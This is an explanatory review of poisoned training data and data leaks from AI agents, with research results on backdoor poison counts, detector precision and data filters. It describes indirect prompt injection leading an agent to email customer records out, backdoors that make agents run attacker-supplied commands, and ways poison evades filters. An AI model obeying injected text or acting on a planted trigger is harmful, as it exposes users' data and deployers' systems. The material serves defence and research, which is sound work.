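# Detecting Poisoned Data During Model Training and Data Leaks from AI Agents at Runtime

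## Poisoned training data, data leaks from agents, and how detectors are scored

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Exfiltration is the movement of data to a party not entitled to it. It has become a particular worry with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A poisoning detector runs while a model trains and looks for planted examples or their effects on the model. A leak detector runs while an agent works and looks for sensitive data in what the agent writes and in the requests it sends to its tools.

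The two problems overlap when poisoned training data teaches a model to leak data. For both problems, attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

### The stages of training

A language model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from the text before it. Developers usually train one in several stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the sequence used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions.

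In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of raw internet text, most of it low quality. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of requests paired with ideal answers. For preference training, people compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. In reinforcement learning, the language model then answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts its weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

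An outsider's data can enter at any of these points, but pretraining is the most exposed because of its scale. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text. Developers scrape the web to get that much text, and no staff could read it all, so anyone who can put text on a public page may end up contributing. Some publishers also distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to the user. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next user downloads.

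Fine-tuning and preference datasets are smaller, but developers often gather them from many people, and one dishonest contributor can submit bad answers or deliberately wrong comparisons. Reinforcement learning then passes on to the model whatever the reward model learned from those comparisons. If the reinforcement learning prompts come from users, outsiders' text also enters training directly.

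The size of the dataset limits which tests a defender can run. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, observe that pretraining attacks are difficult to detect because nobody can vouch for the quality of so much data. A team with 20,000 fine-tuning examples can run a compute-heavy test on each one, but for a web-scale corpus, only tests that use little compute per example are realistic.

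Many companies skip pretraining and start from someone else's model. If that model is already corrupted, the attack is called model poisoning, and they cannot find it by inspecting their own training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such corruption survived further fine-tuning and safety training.

### Backdoors and triggers

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, or wrong about one chosen subject. Detection is most concerned with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a file path or a whole situation. For example, Vassilev and colleagues mention a backdoor from poisoned preference data that turns a single word or phrase into a universal jailbreak, so that including it in a request makes the model give answers it would otherwise refuse. They call the trigger a "backdoor pattern"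 in their glossary, and some authors call the corrupted model a trojan.

A backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. The attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, because users would otherwise soon notice the odd behaviour. The developer's test questions will almost certainly not contain the trigger either, and the model can perform as well on them as a clean one.

Experiments on backdoors often report an attack success rate and a poison rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The poison rate is the share of training examples, or of training tokens, that are poisoned. A hundred poisoned examples are 0.5% of a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples but 0.00001% of a corpus of a billion documents. Whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate or on the number of poisoned examples is an empirical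 question, and the answer greatly affects how worried a developer with a huge corpus should be.

### How an agent works, and how data gets out

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt, reads the output, runs any tool called in the output, and puts the result into the next prompt. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a tool, with arguments such as a search term or an email address. The model's context is the text available to it at a given moment.

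An online shop might use a support agent with three tools, which read the customer database, open web pages and send email. When a customer writes to ask why a parcel is late, the software assembles a context from the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the tools and the customer's message. The model responds with a tool call to look up the order. The software runs it and adds the customer's record to the context, including their name, home address, telephone number and past purchases. The model then makes a call to open the delivery company's tracking page, and the software adds the page's text to the context. Finally, the model writes an email as a tool call whose arguments are a recipient, a subject line and a body.

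The model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text to access the database or the mail server. A detector can therefore run between the model's request and the software's action.

By the time the agent writes its email, its context holds both a private record and text from a web page that a stranger may have written. Prompt injection exploits this mixture by placing text in the material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is possible because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel, so nothing in the format marks the tracking page as information only. They compare this weakness to the old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. An injection is direct if the user plants the instruction and indirect if a third party plants it in a page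 or document, in which case the user is often the victim.

Suppose the tracking page contains a sentence asking for the customer's details to be emailed to an outside address, and the model complies. The customer's record then leaves in an email that the mail server handles like any other. Email is one of this agent's sinks, which are places where data can leave a system. The browser is another, though people tend to overlook it. Opening a web page sends its address to the site's server, so anything written into that address goes to whoever runs the site. Researchers have demonstrated leaks by both routes. An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved, for instance by pasting one customer's record into a reply to another.

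Leak detection is hard largely because the same data in the same kind of tool call can be either legitimate or a leak. The shop wants its agent to put a customer's home address into an email to that customer, but sending the address to someone else is a leak. A detector that only recognises addresses will flag both emails, and one that only checks whether the agent may use email will flag neither. A backdoored model makes detection harder still, since it might start leaking in response to a trigger in an innocent-looking message, with no injected instruction for a detector to find.

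The law and the main reference works use slightly different terms for these threats. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to "data poisoning" and "confidentiality attacks". Under an amendment that the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products. NIST's taxonomy lists data poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks, and places leaks from an agent's tools and data under indirect prompt injection, as "compromising connected resources". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attackers' methods, mentions poisoned training data as a way to keep access to a system. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*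 covers sensitive data sent out in a tool's input parameters.

### Where detectors sit

Detectors can work at five points between data collection and the moment a leak crosses the network. The right-hand column shows each point for the shop's support agent, assuming the shop fine-tunes its model on old support tickets.

| When | What the detector examines | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The text and origin of the training data | The old support tickets |
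| During training | Loss, gradients and activations, which are numbers that training produces as it runs | The weight changes that each batch of tickets calls for |
| At a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | The weights, and the model's behaviour in tests | Replies to test messages from a half-trained model |
| Before a tool call runs | The tool's name and arguments | The recipient and body of an unsent email |
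| As data leaves | Network traffic | The web address that the browser tool requests |

The position of a detector determines how people can respond to an alarm. Before training, the shop can drop a suspicious ticket. An alarm during training may mean going back to an earlier checkpoint. If a test on a checkpoint reveals a backdoor, the harmful behaviour is already in the weights, and someone has to remove it or train again. An alarm on a tool call can still come in time to stop the email. A network monitor is the last chance to stop a leak, and unlike a check on tool calls, it also covers traffic from any program the agent has started.

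According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, some methods take hours to days to thoroughly analyze a dataset with millions of examples. That may be tolerable before a long training run, but it is far too slow for checking a tool call while a customer waits for an answer.

### Recall, false positives and rare attacks

Three quantities describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real attacks or poisoned examples that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, so it measures how often an alarm deserves attention.

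Precision follows from the other two once one knows how common bad items are. Let p be the share of all items that are bad, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N items there are pN bad ones, of which the detector flags prN. There are (1 − p)N harmless ones, of which it flags (1 − p)fN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the support agent makes 100,000 tool calls in a month and 100 of them are leaks, so p is 0.1%. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the leaks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless calls. Precision is 95 out of 1,094, or about 8.7%, so reviewers go through eleven or twelve alarms for each real leak. If only one call in 100,000 is a leak, precision drops to roughly 0.1%.

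Precision is low because harmless calls so outnumber leaks that flagging even a small fraction of them produces far more false alarms than detected leaks. With p at 0.1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to about 49%. As a rule of thumb, a detector with high recall needs a false positive rate about as low as the attack rate for half of its alarms to be real.

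This also makes published precision figures misleading. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless items, the same detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99%. Only the mix of items has changed. Recall and the false positive rate carry over to real use somewhat better, but only if the test items resemble the real ones, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers in this field routinely report results that can't be compared, and that new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen.

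For training data, p is the poison rate, which can be very small. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 100 of them poisoned, the same detector would remove 95 poisoned documents and about 100,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.1%. Such low precision may be acceptable here, because no person needs to read the discarded documents and a developer can usually spare 1% of a corpus. The five poisoned documents that remain are probably the greater concern. However, the harmless documents that a filter discards are not a random sample. The Alan Turing Institute warns that false positives fall on legitimate but unusual examples, which reduces the diversity of the data, and that it is often unclear whether an unusual example is poisoned. Low precision is harder to accept for the support agent, because each false alarm delays a real customer's email or takes up a reviewer's time.

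Most detectors assign each item a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. A stricter threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the recall. Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But the AUC includes thresholds too loose to use in practice, such as those that flag a third of all harmless items, so a detector with a high AUC may still catch very little at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When attacks are rare, recall at a stated low false positive rate is more useful than the AUC.

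## How little poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor

If a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, large models would be the hardest to poison because they train on the most data. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens would need to plant 260 million tokens. Earlier experiments on pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus offers no protection, and a detector has to find the same few poisoned documents among a larger number of harmless ones.

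### About 250 documents at every size tested

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

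The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the team could measure this directly on a model fresh from pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning. The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is close to random and its tokens are hard to predict. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

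The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold difference in the poison rate had little effect on the result.

The pattern held in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. However, a model needed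 more poisoned examples if many of them fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to send out the user's credentials alongside its normal work. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and again found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the training set.

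### What the gibberish test leaves open

Producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor behaviour can be, while an agent that leaks data has to write a working tool call with the right arguments. Souly and colleagues left the study of backdoors in agents to future work, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their main result therefore concerns raw pretrained models and does not establish that 250 web pages can corrupt a finished product.

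### A pretraining backdoor in a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for the user's computer. The attacker wanted the agent to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script later, so one successful command can lead to almost any harm, including exfiltration.

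The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An employee of the targeted company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the agent is in use.

The researchers also compared two styles of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 92.7% of the time using prose, against 3.2% using imitated conversations. Filtering by format is therefore unlikely to catch the more effective documents, because they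 have no special format.

The table gives the results for the prose documents after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
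| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On average, larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, but individual runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs, which differed only in their random seeds, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The file paths in the tests did not appear in any poisoned document. When the researchers tested paths that did appear, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, so the model had learned to react to a whole family of paths. A defender who searched for one exact phrase would miss the other paths that trigger the backdoor.

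Test results also depend on when in training the model is tested. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on only 0.4% of prompts, because it had not yet learned the format of agent requests. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the figure rose to 13.1%. A test of the pretrained checkpoint alone could easily have missed the backdoor.

### Why 32 tries matter

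Hu and colleagues' 92.7% success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the attacker's command. They argue that this measure suits the threat because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The chance that the agent runs the command on a given occasion is 50.9%, which is still very high.

The choice of measure matters more for the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would have at least one success in 32 tries. The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts, where the model wrote the command in roughly one try out of six. Even a tester who knew the trigger could therefore repeat a single prompt dozens of times and find nothing, and would do better to try many different prompts.

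### Fixed counts and fixed rates

In Hu and colleagues' corpus, a poison rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents at the length they used. When they planted only 250 documents, no finished agent of any size wrote the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote it at least once on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single run.

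The document counts in the two studies are not quite comparable, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents therefore contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. With about the same amount of poisoned text, the gibberish backdoor worked fully on a raw pretrained model, while the command backdoor was barely present in a finished agent. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on the training that follows. Hu and colleagues' main experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed number.

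Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in much larger corpora when they trained *Gaperon*, a family of open French-English models from the French research institute Inria. They used two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words, which switch the model's output from English to French or to German. For each trigger, they showed the model 25,600 poisoned samples once each, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of other text, roughly ten times the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' study. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 98% to 99% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion.

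Training on trillions of clean tokens evidently did not remove the backdoors. But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times 250, and Godey and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work, so the threshold at this scale is still unknown. They released the models as a testbed for detection research. *LLM Forensics* (2026) and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) both use these models to study how a trigger works inside a model, and both caution that backdoors with other behaviours may work differently.

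The poison rate does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much a model's performance on clean text suffers as the poison rate ε grows. They do not measure backdoors at all. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

Here C is a constant, and the exponent a was generally not a whole number. This is surprising because a would be 2 if a little poison moved the weights smoothly by an amount proportional to ε. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, the error that training minimises, so a small shift in the weights would raise the loss in proportion to the square of that shift.

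To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified model exactly. It is a linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal, and the learner clips extreme values to limit the influence of poison. A number q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer: the chance of a value above t is t to the power −q. The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn:

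- If each feature has only a few clean examples, a = q/(q + 2). One poisoned example can outweigh them, and the poison rate determines how many features are hit.
- If each feature has very many clean examples, a = 2 − 2/q. Every feature receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

For q = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

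This suggests why a backdoor might depend on the count of poisoned examples even though general quality depends on the rate. Clean text contains very few examples of a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to dilute what the model learns about the trigger from the poisoned examples. This is only an analogy, because the exact results apply to the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues say its link to language models rests on unproven assumptions.

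### What this means for a filter's recall

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents must reach the model for a backdoor to work, and that a filter has recall r. If an attacker plants N documents, (1 − r)N get through on average. The attacker therefore needs

N = 250 / (1 − r)

An attacker must plant 2,500 documents against a filter with 90% recall, 25,000 against one with 99% recall, and 250,000 against one with 99.9% recall. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the chance that a planted web page enters a corpus.

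A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would let 250 out of 2,500 through, and 2,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used would be only 0.0016% of their largest model's corpus. To cut the 2,500 down to 100, a number that never planted a backdoor in their runs, a filter would need 96% recall. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and they consider it more practical to monitor the agent's actions.

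The calculation makes some generous assumptions, including a threshold of 250 documents, which comes from the gibberish backdoor. If a behaviour needed 500,000 documents, the attacker would have to plant 5 million to get enough past the same filter, so even a mediocre filter could be a real obstacle to more complex attacks.

It also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. If an attacker writes all the documents in one style, the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A recall of 90% could then mean that nine attackers in ten fail completely, while the tenth needs only the original 250 documents. An attacker with access to the filter can also test documents against it and publish only those that pass. The filter then catches almost none of that attacker's documents, even if its developers measured a high recall.

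### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the backdoor

Developers routinely compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. When they tested the finished agents on 300 ordinary command-line requests, none of the poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command. Souly and colleagues' Pythia backdoor likewise changed the scores on eight benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

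The trigger is so rare that a test is unlikely to include it. Even if one request in 10,000 contained it, a test set of 300 requests would have only a 3% chance of including the trigger. If it did, and the agent wrote the attacker's command, the scoring software would mark one answer wrong, lowering the score by a third of a percentage point. Random differences between training runs can easily be larger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the correct first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

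Testing phrases that resemble the trigger also does little to reveal a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried such phrases on their poisoned Pythia model, they usually did not activate the backdoor. After further training on clean text, they almost never did.

General text quality is no better as a warning sign, because the poison rates are so low. Suppose that poisoning 1% of a corpus raised perplexity on clean text by 5%. Poisoning 0.00016% would then raise it by 0.0008% with an exponent of 1, or by about 0.06% with an exponent of ½. A developer would struggle to notice either change, particularly without an unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison. Halder and colleagues warn, however, that their law may not extend to very small rates.

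A drop in scores can also come from fine-tuning on clean data. On a tool-use benchmark, Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored 6 to 8 points lower than the model they started from. An agent that the researchers fine-tuned only on clean data lost a comparable amount.

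## Screening training data by its text and origin

Benchmarks on a finished model are likely to miss a backdoor, so developers also look for poisoned documents in the training data. They can do this before paying to train the model, by checking a document's origin, its text, or the activations it produces in an existing model.

### Source records, hashes and duplicates

A source record lists where each document came from and when the developer collected it. It can include a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who downloads a dataset from a list of web addresses can recompute each hash and discard files that no longer match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps its contents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such an attack could have poisoned 0.01% of either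 of two large image datasets for about $60. But a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so the check misses any poison the file already contained. It also discards harmless pages that have had ordinary edits.

Deduplication software measures how much text documents share and keeps one from each group of near-copies. It works against attackers who reuse the same text. Zhang and colleagues studied tools that website owners use to feed machine-generated text to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive behind many training corpora, stored 704 pages from three such sites. One site served the same few pages under many addresses, so its 179 stored pages contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two generated new text, and deduplication would remove only 16 of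 their 525 pages. A blocklist of known bad hashes also misses newly generated text.

Reddit users had disclosed all three sites, so Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for public announcements of these tools, though this only helps against attackers who publicize their tools.

### Perplexity, rare strings and quality filters

A perplexity filter runs each document through a language model and discards those with the highest perplexity. A rare-string filter compares word frequencies in the suspect data with those in a reference dataset and flags examples containing heavily overrepresented words. Both look for statistically unusual text, so they are suited to detecting crude triggers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter on a known backdoor dataset marked by the made-up word "BadMagick". It caught every poisoned example and flagged no harmless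 ones.

Poison Fountain, one of the tools in Zhang and colleagues' study, generates readable text and code with deliberate errors. Its text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, a widely used corpus of filtered web text. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to discard the genuine text first.

Developers also run data through curation pipelines, which are sequences of filters meant to improve quality. Some filters are simple rules, such as those on the proportion of symbols, and others are classifiers trained to recognise good text. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a public pipeline, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Human annotators had found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoned code. The share was 65.2% among the files that passed, so the pipeline barely selected against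 errors.

For text, the filters removed much of the poison but also removed genuine writing. Three pipelines kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of Poison Fountain's prose, and most of the removals came from one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. The pipeline that kept 13.0% of the poison kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, and the strictest pipeline discarded nearly 99% of FineWeb. Of web pages filled with meaningless generated text, 91.9% passed the FineWeb pipeline when their paragraphs ended with punctuation, but only 16.4% passed without that punctuation, which an attacker can easily add.

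Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so they do not know how much harm it would do. They did test three published poisoning attacks that are known to work, and the pipelines passed the poisoned and clean versions at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

### Can poisoned comments reach a training corpus?

Many web pages let strangers post comments, and crawlers save the comments along with the page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimate how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, calculates the chance of passing each step among the pages that passed the previous one, then multiplies these chances.

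The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the altered pages through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
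| The planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. A sensible attacker would try only pages with comment sections, which cuts the number to about 6,300.

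Real attacks would probably need more attempts. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments without an account, and sites may have spam protection that isn't visible in a saved copy. The figure of 250 also comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the poisoned documents were more than 30 times as long as these comments. Matching that amount of poisoned text would take more than 8,000 comments in the corpus and over 200,000 attempts on pages with comment sections. Graf and colleagues consider even a million attempts feasible with automated posting.

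Pages with planted, poisoned comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. They also had a language model repeatedly rewrite comments using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. A likely explanation for both results is that the filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the score.

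Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web text before training on it. This was a fairly good defence against artificial-looking poison. Answers made of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but false claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%.

Graf and colleagues propose using a page's origin as well as its text. A developer could remove comments, distrust pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different dates and flag newly added comments. They did not test these proposals.

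### Checking claims against a knowledge base

In an early demonstration of fluent, false training text, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

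The researchers' countermeasure used a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software compared the medical claims in each passage with the graph and flagged passages whose claims did not match. The review reports 91.9% recall and 81.3% precision.

Alber and colleagues applied this filter to the model's answers. It could in principle screen training documents too, but precision would drop sharply if only one document in 100,000 contained misinformation. The filter also flags true findings too new to be in its graph. It offers little protection against backdoors, since no reference database covers invented technical facts like those in Hu and colleagues' prose documents.

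### Language models as raters

A developer can instead ask a language model to read each example and rate how suspicious it is. The rater needs instructions on what to look for, and it works well when the poison is obvious. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a rater given no details of the attack caught all the "BadMagick" examples, with a false positive rate of 6%.

Errors that take expertise to spot are harder to screen for. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the written criteria their human annotators used to find mistakes in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the humans was 0.92.

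Raters also struggle when poisoned examples look like ordinary work. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which a contributor plants natural-looking examples to extract proprietary data from the fine-tuned model. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model rater had little success against it, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a model rate 100 conversations from each of three datasets poisoned with covert loyalty to a politician. Among the top-rated conversations, 5 of 7 were poisoned at a poison rate of 12.5%, 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. These counts are tiny and don't measure recall.

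Comparing examples with one another may work better than rating each one separately, at least for datasets of captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that ranks every example on six features, such as recurring text, and removes those that rank as suspicious on several of them. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Some attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded, and it also removed harmless examples from datasets with no poison.

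### Persona vectors

Training data can change a model's character in ways that a person reading the data wouldn't expect. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which can help predict such changes before training.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes how to find one. The model answers questions under a prompt that encourages the trait and again under a prompt that suppresses it, and a second model discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026)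 uses a similar recipe with 150 activations on each side. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, the direction is

v = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

To score a training example with question x and answer y, the developer runs it through the model, averages the activations a(x, y) over the answer, and measures how far they point along v. Some questions bring out a trait whatever the answer, so Chen and colleagues subtract the result for the model's own answer, y′, to the same question:

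score = (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v

A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would. A dataset's average score predicts which way training will push the model, and the individual scores identify the examples responsible. Scoring requires the model to write its own answer to every question, which is practical for a fine-tuning set but not for a web-scale corpus.

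Later work broadly supports the method. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) says the original result showed that the vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining such vectors with gradients improves accuracy.

A score based only on the data and the original model cannot fully predict the outcome of training, because the outcome also depends on how the developer trains. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which a model trained on insecure code moved towards a misaligned persona under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. Both runs used identical data, so the score would have been the same for each.

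The developer must also choose the traits to look for. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require defining a direction for each trait. It averages the model's activations over the whole dataset, adds the result to the untrained model's activations while that model answers test questions, and checks the answers for unwanted behaviour. The test questions still have to cover the behaviour that the poisoned data causes.

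### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In one setup where the teacher was told to love wolves, the share of the student's answers about favourite animals that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. A text filter would not detect this preference in the training data, because the lists contained only numbers.

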